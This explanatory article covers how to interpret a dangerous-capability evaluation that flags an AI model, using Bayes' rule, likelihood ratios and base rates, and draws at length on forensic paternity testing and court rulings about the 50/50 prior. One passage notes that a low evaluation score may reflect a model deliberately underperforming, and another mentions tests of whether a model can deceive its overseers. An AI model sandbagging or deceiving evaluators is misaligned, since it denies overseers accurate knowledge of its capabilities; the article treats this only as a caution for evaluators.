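# Prior odds and base rates when a dangerous-capability evaluation flags an AI model

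## What does it mean for an evaluation to flag a model as dangerous?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or can help a person do it. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and publish many of the results, usually in a document called a system card. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by an industry body of AI developers, names three areas of testing: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sophisticated cyberattacks; and AI research that runs without people. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive its overseers.

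### The tests and the thresholds

The cheapest kind of evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of grading the answers. A benchmark for biology might ask about laboratory methods or show a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Agent tasks are longer: the model gets tools and a goal, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of test software, and works towards it by itself over many steps. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the part of an attacker, try to get dangerous help out of the model, and judge how good the help was. (The term is loose. It often means trying to break a model's safeguards, which is a different exercise.)

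Uplift trials measure how much better ordinary people do at a task with the model than with the usual tools, such as web search. This improvement is called uplift, and measuring it requires a comparison group. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends three arms: people working with the usual tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-only arm helps detect when participants merely pass on what the model wrote. The paper proposes dividing the performance of people with the model by the performance of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means no uplift and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well. It criticizes red-teaming reports for rarely including a baseline of people working without the model, which leaves open how much of the dangerous help a determined person could have found anyway.

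Every test of whether a model can help build a weapon uses a safe task that resembles the dangerous one in some respects. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, therefore describes the results as imperfect proxies for risk.

To interpret a score on a proxy task, someone must first decide how much ability is too much. This capability threshold is the level at which a developer or regulator calls for stronger safeguards. Thresholds are usually described in words rather than numbers. A model reaches the lower chemical and biological weapons threshold set by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. This threshold is called CB-1. The higher threshold,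 CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the rare specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing such weapons.

Developers sometimes revise their capability thresholds. Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold on May 26, 2026, according to its policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). A revision like this can put a model on the other side of the threshold even though the model hasn't changed. From here on, a "dangerous" model is therefore one whose real ability is above a stated capability threshold. The term does not imply that the model is inclined to cause harm or that its safeguards are weak.

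### One flag, three claims

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two releases of a single underlying model, gives a biological example. Anthropic ran three automated evaluations that bear on the lower threshold, each with its own mark. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long agent tasks in virology, where the mark was 0.80. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where the mark was the human expert average of 0.221. The third evaluation tested whether the model could design DNA that gene-synthesis companies' screening would miss. Even the "low concern" mark for this evaluation required success on all ten target pathogens, and the model succeeded on one.

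Biologists and chemists also tried the model. The biologists gave it a median uplift score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0.

Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the lower threshold. It said that it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model does, and that it is treating this one as over the threshold as a precaution, with the corresponding safeguards. The summary at the front of the same document uses firmer wording, in which Anthropic judges that the model has the capabilities, with some uncertainty. Someone who reads only the summary gets a somewhat different idea of what the tests established.

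A person who hears that an evaluation has flagged a model might take the news in any of three ways:

- the model passed the test;
- the model is above the threshold;
- harm will follow.

The claim that the model passed the test is close to a plain fact. Anyone with the score sheet can check that the model's score of 0.87 is above the threshold of 0.80.

The conclusion that a flagged model is above the threshold is an inference, and it can be wrong for several reasons. CSET compares the model to a student who aces an exam without understanding the subject. The training data may have included the test questions. The information the model supplied may be easy to find with a web search, in which case it adds little to what an attacker could already do. The grading can also be wrong. Anthropic conceded that the automatic scoring of its DNA test may reject some approaches that would work and accept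 some designs that would not yield a functioning virus, and it doubts the test enough that it plans to drop it. Several of the published scores also come from an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had left without safeguards, because models with safeguards tend to refuse such tasks.

An evaluation can also fail to flag a model that is above the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a low score may reflect a refusal, poor prompting, or deliberate underperformance by the model, and that a model that fails with today's tools may succeed with tools that appear after its release.

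The claim that harm will follow is much larger, because it also depends on conditions outside the model. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an attacker's resources to a ladder. A model may add rungs, but it doesn't supply enriched uranium or a trained laboratory team, and whether the ladder reaches the gate depends on what the attacker already had. A novice and a state weapons programme can get very different results from the same model. Predicting harm also requires knowing how many people want to cause it and whether the developer's safeguards would stop them.

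Musheno contrasts two results to separate capability from harm. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-step set of tasks. The contrast arguably also matters for Anthropic's lower threshold, which is about making and using a weapon, because a person can write a good protocol without being able to carry it out. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, though, so the null result is weak evidence about current ones.

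Base rates and prior odds affect how likely it is that a model which passed the test really has the ability that the threshold describes. Whether harm would then follow is a separate question that needs its own evidence, even if we were certain that the model had the ability.

To ask the question properly one needs to know what counts as passing. A flag, or positive result, is an evaluation outcome that counts, by a rule fixed beforehand, as a sign that the model is above the threshold. "Scores more than 0.80 on the virology tasks" is a rule of this kind. For the higher biological threshold the rule is harder to find. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and judged it to be below that threshold, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict but objected that nobody outside could tell what higher number would have changed it. This is more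 than a complaint about transparency. Error rates belong to rules. If nobody can state which results would have counted as positive, nobody can work out how often a positive result is wrong. (Even where a rule exists, some flags mean only that the developer could not rule the ability out, which is a weaker thing to report.)

### From a flag to a probability

Two numbers describe how well a test distinguishes dangerous models from others. Sensitivity is the probability that the test flags a model that is dangerous, and the false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a model that is not. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result indicates that a model is dangerous. It is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by the probability of the same result if it is not. For a flag, that is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. A ratio of 1 means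 that the flag gives no information about whether the model is dangerous. A test that flagged every model would have this ratio, because its sensitivity and false-positive rate would both be 100%.

Neither number depends on how many dangerous models there are. The base rate is the share of models in a stated group, called the reference class, that are dangerous. The choice of group matters because the base rate among all AI models ever released is surely far lower than the base rate among the handful at the frontier this year. The prior probability is how likely it is that this particular model is dangerous before anyone knows the result. A base rate is often the best starting point for a prior, but an evaluator may also know things about the model, such as how it compares with its predecessor, that raise or lower the prior. The posterior probability is how likely it is that the model is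 dangerous given the result.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, so a probability of 10% is odds of 10 to 90, or 1 to 9, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. To go back, divide the odds by one plus the odds. In this form Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is a single multiplication:

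**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The derivation is short. Write D for "the model is dangerous" and F for "the test flags it", and read P(D | F) as the probability of D given F. Bayes' rule in its usual form gives one equation for a dangerous model and one for a model that is not:

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / P(F)

P(not D | F) = P(F | not D) × P(not D) / P(F)

Dividing the upper line by the lower cancels P(F), the overall probability of a flag, which is usually the hardest term to know. The left side is then the posterior odds, and the right side is the prior odds, P(D) / P(not D), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(F | D) / P(F | not D).

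Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. These figures are invented, but most people would regard such a test as good. Its likelihood ratio for a flag is 90 divided by 10, or 9, so a flag multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, whatever those odds were. If the test does not flag the model, the ratio is 10 divided by 90, and the odds fall to a ninth of what they were.

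The test flags 90% of dangerous models, but that does not mean 90% of flagged models are dangerous. The two statements are easy to confuse because they sound alike, but the first is a share of all dangerous models and the second is a share of all flagged models. An UnHerd article on judges and probability (2024) illustrates the mistake with the fact that only one human in eight billion is the President of the United States, from which it does not follow that there is a one-in-eight-billion chance that the President is human.

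The mistake is less absurd with the imaginary test, and so harder to notice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous (again, an invented figure). Working as specified, the test flags 90 of the 100 dangerous models and 10% of the other 900, which is another 90. Half of the 180 flagged models are therefore dangerous, but somebody who read the sensitivity as the answer would have said 90%. The odds form gives the correct answer faster, since multiplying prior odds of 1 to 9 by 9 gives 1 to 1.

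A similar mistake in law is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, illustrate it with the trial of Sally Clark, an English mother accused of killing her two babies. An expert medical witness testified that the probability of both dying from natural causes was one in 73 million. Even if that figure had been sound, it would have been the probability of the deaths given that Clark was innocent, not the probability that she was innocent given the deaths, which the court needed. To work that out, the court would also have had to consider how rare it is for a mother to kill two of her children, which is also very rare. Clark was convicted in 1999 and spent three years in prison before an appeal court overturned the conviction. The equivalent mistake with an AI evaluation would be to argue that because the test flags only 10% of models that are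 not dangerous, a flagged model has only a 10% chance of not being dangerous.

People can still misread the result when a report quotes the likelihood ratio instead of the sensitivity. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a recent criminal case in which the prosecution committed the fallacy, and argues that expert witnesses still lack guidance on how to avoid it when they report likelihood ratios. A listener who hears that a dangerous model is nine times as likely to be flagged as a safe one may well conclude that the flagged model is nine times as likely to be dangerous as not. Those would be the posterior odds, which equal the likelihood ratio only when the prior odds are 1 to 1. Critics have faulted forensic analysts for assuming this 50/50 prior.

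## Why did forensic analysts assume 50/50 odds, and why were they criticised?

The 50/50 prior became a habit in paternity testing. For decades, blood tests could clear a man but did little to implicate him. Ellman and Kaye report in *Probabilities and Proof* (1979) that ABO blood typing left, on average, 86.6% of men as possible fathers, and courts declined to hear such weak evidence against a man. Tissue typing and then DNA profiling made a match strong evidence that the man was the father, and judges and juries wanted to know how strong. Laboratories gave them a percentage, the "probability of paternity". Calculating it required a prior, and nearly every laboratory used 50%.

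### How a paternity index becomes a percentage

The laboratory compares DNA from the mother, the child and the accused man at a set of places called markers. If the man could not have passed on what the child must have got from its father, the test excludes him. Otherwise the analyst calculates a paternity index for each marker. The index is the probability that this man would pass on the version the child inherited from its father, divided by the probability of drawing that version at random from the men of the relevant population. The analyst then multiplies the indexes to get a combined index, which is a likelihood ratio.

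Ellman and Kaye work through a case with a single blood type. The child has type A1, the mother has type O, and the accused man has type A1, as does one man in five. On some simplifying assumptions, a match is certain if he is the father and has a one-in-five chance if he isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 5. If the other evidence makes it 50% likely that he is the father, the match raises that to five in six, or 83%.

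In general, with L for the combined index and p for the prior probability:

**probability of paternity = pL / (pL + 1 − p)**

When p is 0.5, the formula simplifies to L / (L + 1), and the prior no longer appears in it. In the Connecticut Supreme Court's *State v. Skipper* (1994), a sexual assault case, the index was 3,496 and the prosecution's expert put the probability of paternity at 99.97%, which is 3,496 divided by 3,497. He called this "simply a conversion" of the index into a percentage. He never testified that he had assumed a prior, so the judges had to infer from the formula that he had used 50%.

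People can also assume 50/50 prior odds without using a formula. In DNA-View's *Assumptions in the "probability of paternity"* (1997), forensic mathematician Charles Brenner gives an example from the O.J. Simpson murder case. Blood at the crime scene matched Simpson's with a likelihood ratio of 200, and the press reported odds of 200 to 1 that the blood was his. The reporters had unknowingly assumed even prior odds. No AI laboratory appears to have adopted a 50/50 prior as policy, but someone reading about an evaluation can assume one in the same way.

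In paternity testing the assumption became official. Joint guidelines from the American Medical Association and the American Bar Association provided for it in 1976. The 2002 version of the Uniform Parentage Act, a model law for US states, presumes that a man is the father if his probability of paternity is at least 99% "using a prior probability of 0.50" and his index is at least 100. (With that prior, an index of 100 gives 99.01%, so the two conditions come to almost the same thing.)

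### The reasons offered for equal priors

Some analysts have defended 50% as fair. In the Kentucky Supreme Court's *Alfred Ivey Jr. v. Commonwealth of Kentucky* (2016), a rape case, the prosecution's DNA expert had testified that she chose 50% to avoid giving weight to either side, and that no other number would be neutral. This reasoning rests on an old rule called the principle of indifference, which assigns each of n possibilities a probability of 1/n when there is no reason to think any of them more likely than the rest. With two possibilities, each gets a probability of 50%.

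The principle of maximum entropy leads to the same place by calculation. The entropy of a set of probabilities measures how evenly they are spread, and its formula is:

**H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ**

Under the principle, an analyst chooses the prior with the highest entropy among those that fit what is known. For two possibilities, the entropy is 1 bit at 50/50, about 0.47 bits at 90/10, and zero if one is certain. An analyst who knows only the list of possibilities therefore always assigns them equal probabilities.

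In 2006, a committee of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published its *Conclusion Scale for Shoeprint and Toolmarks Examinations*, a six-level scale for stating how confident an examiner is that, say, a particular shoe left a print. According to Biedermann and Hicks (2019), in *Letter to the Editor*, the committee wrote that scientists "must make scientific estimations of the prior odds" and referred them to principles such as maximum entropy, which meant equal priors. The majority wanted a full posterior probability because, they said, judges and juries in many countries expect a clear answer about how probable it is that the shoe made the print. Other members objected to the use of these mathematical models, and the final scale allowed examiners to report only a likelihood ratio if they preferred.

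Equal priors are 50/50 only if the possibilities are divided into two. Dividing them into "he is the father" and "he is not the father" does this by grouping together every other man who could be the father. Ellman and Kaye suppose that the mother lived in Los Angeles and that about two million men there could have fathered the child. A test that excludes 95% of men leaves 100,000 of them, so if all were equally likely at the start, a man who matches has a one in 100,000 chance of being the father. The match has a likelihood ratio of 20, which with a 50% prior gives the same man a 95% probability of paternity.

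The same principle, applied to the same evidence, gives either 95% or 0.001%, and neither figure is reliable. Ellman and Kaye reject the Los Angeles calculation too, because mothers do not accuse men at random and there is nearly always other evidence. But the example shows that indifference does not by itself lead to 50%. In *Griffith v. State*, a 1998 Texas case, an expert explained the 50% prior by saying that the tested man either is or is not the father. The same is true of every man in Los Angeles, and they cannot all have a 50% chance of being the father.

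### Priors for the missing

People who identify the dead after disasters have for years given each missing person the same prior, and it is far below 50%. If v people are missing, the usual prior that a set of remains belongs to a particular person is 1/v. After the World Trade Center attack, which killed a little under 3,000 people, analysts set it at about 1 in 3,000.

Budowle, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Use of prior odds for missing persons identifications*, accepted 1/v as a cautious starting point but worried about how analysts move away from it. If a witness says that a missing man lies in a mass grave holding n bodies, some analysts replace 1/v with 1/n. Suppose 1,000 people are missing and the likelihood ratio from the DNA is 10,000. Using 1/1,000, the probability of identity is 91%. If the grave holds ten bodies and the analyst uses 1/10 with the same DNA evidence, the probability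 is 99.91%, which clears the 99.9% threshold they give as an example of what an agency might require. The second figure also assumes that the witness is certainly right, which they call hardly defensible, and an analyst who wants to make an identification has an incentive to shrink the pool. They called for guidelines for "objectively computing prior odds".

Biedermann, Taroni and Margot (2012) objected to that phrase in *Reply to Budowle, Ge, Chakraborty and Gill-King*. They argued that a probability expresses what a person believes given the information they have, and so is not a feature of the world that an agreed procedure could compute. The laws of probability limit the values a probability can take and determine how probabilities combine, but they do not require anyone to start from 1/v. A person may choose to treat all the missing as equally likely, but this is "a subjective choice".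 They also doubted that scientists should write rules for a judgement that courts are better placed to make.

Budowle and colleagues replied in *Response to: Use of prior odds for missing persons identifications* (2012) that this in effect allowed unsupported assumptions. They said that people had already put forward inflated priors in a number of cases, and that data should support any prior an analyst uses.

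Neither side's position supports an automatic 50%, but each seems right about a different thing. Biedermann and colleagues are right that 1/v is a choice, because someone has to decide who belongs in the pool and whether its members are equally likely, and no formula settles that. Some choices can still be worse than others. In the mass grave case, a bad choice could lead to a body being misidentified, and asking for data on how often witnesses are mistaken is a sensible way to catch it.

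### Why critics say 50% is not neutral

Biedermann and Hicks cite three philosophers of probability against the idea that a 50/50 prior expresses no opinion, which accounts for much of the prior's appeal. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who founded the subjective theory of probability, wrote that a belief in equal prior probabilities is "a well defined opinion", as specific as a belief in any other set. He saw no reason to treat it as equivalent to having no opinion. Colin Howson called a uniform prior "just as informative as any other, or as misinformative". Wesley Salmon objected that a prior expresses partial knowledge, so deriving one from ignorance means getting knowledge out of nothing, which he called "epistemological magic".

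Ellman and Kaye point out that a 50% prior favours a finding of paternity, though it might be defended as a neutral choice for a formula that needs some number. Any match with a likelihood ratio even slightly above 1 raises the probability above 50%, and a civil claim need only be more likely true than not. With this prior, every man whom the test fails to exclude is "probably" the father, and a blood type shared by most of the population would be enough to meet the standard of proof. The Kentucky judges similarly remarked that a prior of 50% almost satisfies the civil burden of proof by itself.

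The argument shows that 50% is an opinion, though in some cases that opinion might be about right. But analysts used it whatever the facts of the case. Thompson, Vuille and colleagues (2013), in *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments*, imagine a man who can prove that he is infertile and that he was not on the same planet as the mother when she conceived. An analyst who always assumes 50% would give him the same prior odds of being the father as any other man.

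The law professor David Kaye gave a more realistic example, which the Kentucky Supreme Court adopted in *Ivey*. A man had a vasectomy a year before the conception, and based on medical evidence, the odds that he could father a child are one to a million. His paternity index is 178. His probability of paternity is 99.44% with a 50% prior, but about 1 in 5,600 with the medical odds as the prior. Similar cases have reached the courts. In *O'Bannon v. Azar*, a 1983 Louisiana case, the calculated probability was 99.91% for a man who had had a successful vasectomy. In 1985, a North Carolina court threw out a finding of paternity because it rested on a figure of 95.98% for a man who had also had a vasectomy.

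The facts do not always point so clearly one way. In a New York family court case, *In re M. v. Marvin S*, the man had a low sperm count and a paternity index of 49,111, and the laboratory reported a 99.99% probability of paternity. His expert, David Bing, thought a prior of 1 in 10,000 fitted the fertility evidence better, which would lower the probability to 83%. The mother's expert replied that it would stay above 99% even for priors close to zero. The judge believed her expert and called Bing's conclusions misleading, although Bing's arithmetic was correct. With that index, even a prior of 1 in 1,000 gives only 98%, which is below the 99% the mother's expert claimed.

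The judge was probably still right about the father. The man admitted having sex with the mother at the relevant time, and the judge believed her evidence that she had been with nobody else. Bing conceded that such a fact would raise the prior considerably, and that his own laboratory used 50%. Bing's prior took account of one fact about the case and the laboratory's of none, but Bing's left out the man's admission and the mother's evidence, which mattered most.

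Thompson and colleagues argue that the expert in a trial should not set the prior. To choose a sensible one, the expert would have to weigh all the other evidence, including alibis and the honesty of witnesses, and a geneticist has no special skill at that. Legally, that job belongs to the judge or jury, who hear everything and are instructed on what to presume and what to ignore. Evidence could also be counted twice if a strong police case leads the expert to raise the prior and the jury then adds the same case to the expert's percentage.

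The authors allow an exception for experts who make the decision themselves. A coroner with full responsibility for ruling on a cause of death must consider how likely each cause was beforehand, because nobody else will. The statisticians Berry and Geisser (1982) had made much the same point thirty years earlier in *Inference in Cases of Disputed Paternity*. They observed that a prior must be some person's belief, and that in a paternity trial that person is the juror or the judge.

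Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, give an example of how a judge might set a prior in a burglary case. The judge might start with a prior of 1 in 100 for a suspect whom police found 500 metres away soon afterwards with no alibi, but should start far lower for a suspect found only through a search of a national DNA database. The laboratory's result could be identical in both cases, and a laboratory that assumed a prior of 50% in both would then report the same percentage.

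### The defence from experience

Brenner shares most of these complaints, and calls a report that gives a probability of paternity without mentioning a prior "flat misleading". He nevertheless defends the 50% figure as roughly the historical average, rather than as an expression of ignorance. In his view, the many disputed accusations that laboratories see turn out true or false "close enough to equally often".

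This claim can be checked against laboratory records, and the available figures are all somewhat higher than 50%. Ellman and Kaye cite 1,515 Polish paternity cases from the early 1950s, in which blood tests suggested that about 70% of accusations were true, and a 1963 study of 1,000 cases in New York City, which found about 60%. Brenner's own footnote says about 75% of the men are fathers, but gives no source. Ishola's *DNA Tests*, a News Agency of Nigeria report, gives one commercial laboratory's results for 2025/2026, in which three in four of the men tested were the biological father. That last figure is weak support because people who buy a test from a company are not necessarily in a legal dispute.

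If the true average is 75%, the prior odds are 3 to 1, and assuming 50% understates them by a factor of three. Brenner considers this harmless because the error favours the accused man, and it barely changes the result when the paternity index is in the thousands. So 50% is a bit low as an average for disputed paternity cases, but usable.

Brenner's argument is much better than the one from indifference, because evidence could refute it. If the records had shown that 5% of accused men were fathers, Brenner would have lost his reason for using 50%, while an analyst relying on indifference would have had no reason to change the prior. But because his argument depends on thousands of earlier cases in which a reliable test showed who the father was, it doesn't justify 50/50 odds in other fields. Defending a 50/50 prior for AI models in the same way would require a comparable record of models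 that had been tested and whose real abilities later became known.

An average is still a poor guide to whether a particular man is the father. Ellman and Kaye describe a mother who testifies that she slept with two men, and more often with the one who has since left the state. The prior probability that the man who stayed is the father should be below 50%, whatever the general average is. They add that a court would not let a plaintiff in a contract case present evidence that most defendants in such cases lose. It is hard to see why the same kind of statistic should be acceptable when an expert uses it in a formula.

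Brenner answers that the percentage is conditional. He reads "99.999%, at 50% prior probability" as meaning that *if* the court thinks 50% is a fair starting point, the answer is 99.999%, and a court that thinks otherwise should use another figure. With an index of 100,000, the probability of paternity is still 99.5% even if the defendant's story is so persuasive that the judge thinks only one man in 500 with such a story would be the father. Brenner concludes that the convention is unfair in principle but generally not in practice.

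That seems a reasonable conclusion for modern DNA tests, provided that the people deciding are told about the condition. In *Skipper*, the jury was not told about it.

### The presumption of innocence in American courts

Critics also object that defendants in criminal trials are supposed to be presumed innocent. Thompson and colleagues report that most commentators think a starting probability of 0.5 is far too high to be consistent with that presumption. In several American sexual assault cases the victim had become pregnant, so proving that the defendant was the father came close to proving that he was guilty. Courts have disagreed since the 1980s about whether the jury in such a case may hear a probability of paternity.

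The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Hartman* (1988) that prosecutors cannot use the calculation to prove that the man and the mother had sex, reasoning that it already assumes they did. This objection would be decisive if it were true, but a 50% prior assumes only an even chance that he is the father. New Jersey's highest court made this point in *State v. Spann* (1993), and the Illinois Appellate Court called the Wisconsin reasoning illogical in *People v. Gonis* (2018).

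In *Skipper*, the Connecticut judges accepted that the prior does not assume that sex definitely took place. They objected that it assumes a *substantial chance* that it did, with no basis in the evidence of the case, and they ordered a new trial. They also offered a more general argument, which would rule out any prior:

1. The presumption of innocence requires the prior probability of guilt to be zero.
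2. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so a prior of zero gives a posterior of zero, however strong the DNA evidence.
3. Anyone who gets a useful number out of the rule must therefore have abandoned the presumption of innocence.

The argument fails at the first step, though the second is mathematically correct. As the Texas court replied in *Griffith*, a prior of zero means that the defendant cannot be the father, and presuming someone innocent does not require believing that guilt is impossible. If it did, no jury could rationally convict anybody, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

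Courts in Texas, Kentucky and Illinois have followed this reasoning and admitted the percentage. Thompson and colleagues wrote in 2013 that American courts had generally kept it out of criminal trials, although the *Griffith* line of cases was already growing by then. But the reply from *Griffith* shows only that the prior may be above zero, which is less than some of these courts wanted it to prove. One in a million is also above zero, so justifying 50% takes another argument. For that, the judges in *Griffith* relied on an expert who told them that 50% is neutral.

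A dissenting judge in *Hartman* argued that the 50% figure had a factual basis because the victim had named the defendant in a sworn complaint, so he was not a man picked at random. An accusation is evidence, and it should raise the probability well above that of a random man. But the jury will also hear the victim testify. If the expert's prior already includes her accusation, jurors who add her testimony to the expert's percentage are counting the accusation twice.

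The Illinois court noted that "not zero" does not mean 50%, but it did not decide whether a 50% prior was neutral. It observed that even a prior of 0.001% would have given a posterior probability above 99% for the defendant.

Kentucky's judges went further and corrected their own court's earlier view. In *Butcher v. Commonwealth* (2002), the court had called 50% "a neutral assumption". In *Ivey*, fourteen years later, it called that notion "demonstrably false" and said that the critics "have a point". It still upheld Ivey's conviction, because his paternity index was 11.9 million and the expert had also shown the jury the results for lower priors. With a 1% prior, the probability of paternity was still 99.9991%. One judge agreed only with the result, because he thought that the method was improper for a rape case but that the error had done no harm.

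The evidence against Butcher was weaker, so the choice of prior mattered more. His index was 388, based on eight markers. With a 50% prior, that gives a probability of 99.7%. With a 1% prior, it would have been about 80%, well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The objection based on the presumption of innocence does not carry over to dangerous-capability evaluations, because no AI model is owed that presumption. The other objections do not depend on it, so they still apply. A 50/50 prior about a model would be a definite opinion, and the evaluator would have to reconcile it with whatever else is known about the model.

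### "No effect whatsoever"

The most recent of these decisions is the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal's *Randolph Thomas v. State of Florida* (2025). Thomas was convicted of sexual battery of his girlfriend's daughter, and his DNA matched that of the daughter's child at all fifteen markers. On appeal, he argued that the prosecution's expert had destroyed the presumption of innocence by assuming a 50% probability that he was the father. No Florida court had ruled on this before. The judges agreed with *Griffith* and upheld the conviction.

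When the expert explained the prior to the jury, he made a tempting mistake about 50/50 odds. He said a prior is the ratio of the 50% of a child's DNA that comes from a man to the probability that "any man could be the father", which he said analysts set at 50%. Dividing 0.5 by 0.5 gives 1, so he concluded that "the prior probability has no effect whatsoever on the posterior probability". He said this "renders it effectively zero" and leaves only the genetic evidence.

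The first of the expert's two numbers is irrelevant, because a child gets half its DNA from its father whether or not the father is Thomas. With a 50% prior, the odds that Thomas is the father are also 0.5 divided by 0.5, so the expert reached the correct figure of 1 by incorrect reasoning.

He was right that multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the posterior odds are 287 million to 1, the same as the likelihood ratio. He would also have been right to say that the likelihood ratio does not depend on the prior. Bozza and colleagues explain that making the prior odds ten times higher also makes the posterior odds ten times higher, so the ratio between the two does not change.

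But the expert also told the jury that the likelihood ratio "translates to a probability of paternity of greater than 99.9999996 percent", and this translation works only if the prior odds were even. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the same DNA would have given posterior odds of 287,000 to 1 and a lower percentage. Multiplying by 1 assumes even odds, although it feels like leaving the prior out. The prior was not "effectively zero" either, because a prior of zero would have made Thomas's probability of paternity zero too.

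The expert also told the jury that Thomas was 287 million times more likely to be the father than a random untested man. This is a common misreading of a likelihood ratio, and the Kentucky court had pointed it out in its earlier opinion in *Butcher*. An expert who believes that a 50% prior has no effect is unlikely to notice the mistake.

The Florida judges repeated his claim that the prior is neutral and has no effect. The 50/50 prior made little difference to Thomas, because even if the jury had started from odds of one to a million, an index of 287 million would have given a probability of paternity of about 99.7%. Bozza and colleagues say that evidence this strong "washes out" the prior. An evaluation with a likelihood ratio of 9, like the imaginary one described earlier, is far too weak to do that.

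## How much does the prior change what a positive result means?

Take the imaginary test again. It flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of the others, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose now that 2% of the models in the relevant group are dangerous. (The 2% is as invented as the rest. How common dangerous models really are is a separate and harder question.)

Out of 1,000 such models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are not. The test flags 18 of the dangerous models and 98 of the others, so a flagged model has an 18 in 116, or 15.5%, chance of being dangerous.

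Assuming 50/50 odds means assuming that 500 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. The test flags 450 of these and 50 of the other 500, so 90% of the flagged models are dangerous. The test is equally accurate when the base rate is 2%, but models below the threshold then outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 98 that are below the threshold and only 18 that are dangerous.

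Counting whole models is slower than multiplying odds, but people are more likely to get the right answer that way. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 4% of participants solved problems of this kind when given probabilities, and still only 24% when given counts. Weber and colleagues found that many of their own participants had turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating.

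### Weak tests and strong ones

The table gives the posterior probability after a positive result for four priors and three strengths of evidence. The last column uses the paternity evidence from *Thomas v. State*.

| Prior probability | Likelihood ratio 9 | Likelihood ratio 100 | Likelihood ratio 287 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99.0% | over 99.9999996% |
| 10% | 50% | 91.7% | 99.999997% |
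| 2% | 15.5% | 67.1% | 99.99998% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 99.9997% |

With the weak test, the probability that a flagged model has the capability ranges from near certainty to less than one in a hundred, depending entirely on the prior. A likelihood ratio of 100 is much stronger evidence, but the prior still matters. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, observes that most people would regard such a result as conclusive, but that with a prior of 10% it has an 8% chance of being a false positive. At a prior of 0.1%, ten out of eleven flags are false.

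The prior hardly matters in the last column, even though it changes the odds by the same factor as in the other two. Lowering the prior from 50% to 0.1% makes a mistake 999 times more likely, but still too unlikely to affect anyone's decision.

In *Griffith*, the Texas case that the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal followed, the prosecution's expert said under cross-examination that a prior of 0.1 would have given a lower percentage, but that the man would still have matched the child at six genetic sites. The prior affects the probability inferred from a match, not the match itself. In that case, a prior of 0.1 would have lowered the reported 99.99% only to about 99.9%.

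A hypothesis can remain unlikely even after very strong evidence for it if its prior probability is low enough. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* (Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a DNA result with a likelihood ratio of one million and prior odds of 1 to 10 million, which together give a posterior probability of 9%.

They also describe a doping case in which the DNA in a urine sample was not the athlete's but resembled it closely. The result was about a billion times more probable if the urine came from her sister than if it came from an unrelated person. The scientist reported a 99.9999999% probability that it was the sister's, which is what a ratio of a billion gives with a 50/50 prior. The athlete's lawyer wrote back to say that there was only one minor problem, which was that she didn't have a sister. (She did have a half-sister.)

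The last column also calls for caution because a figure like 287 million reflects the chance that an unrelated man would match, but not the chance of human error. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 cases where the man isn't the father, someone mixes up the samples and reports a match. The likelihood ratio of a *reported* match then can't be higher than about 1,000, however many markers the laboratory compares. With a prior of 0.1%, such a match raises the probability that the man is the father to about 50%.

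### The size of the mistake

The cost of a wrong 50/50 prior has a simple formula. Let π be the right prior probability and LR the likelihood ratio of the flag. The right posterior odds, and the odds that someone with a 50/50 prior would report, are:

right odds = LR × π / (1 − π)

reported odds = LR × 1

Dividing the second by the first cancels the likelihood ratio:

**reported odds / right odds = (1 − π) / π**

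If the right prior is 10%, using a 50/50 prior makes the odds after a positive result 9 times too high. At 2% they are 49 times too high, and at 0.1% they are 999 times too high. These errors are the same size however strong the test is, so a better test can make a bad prior matter less but cannot correct it.

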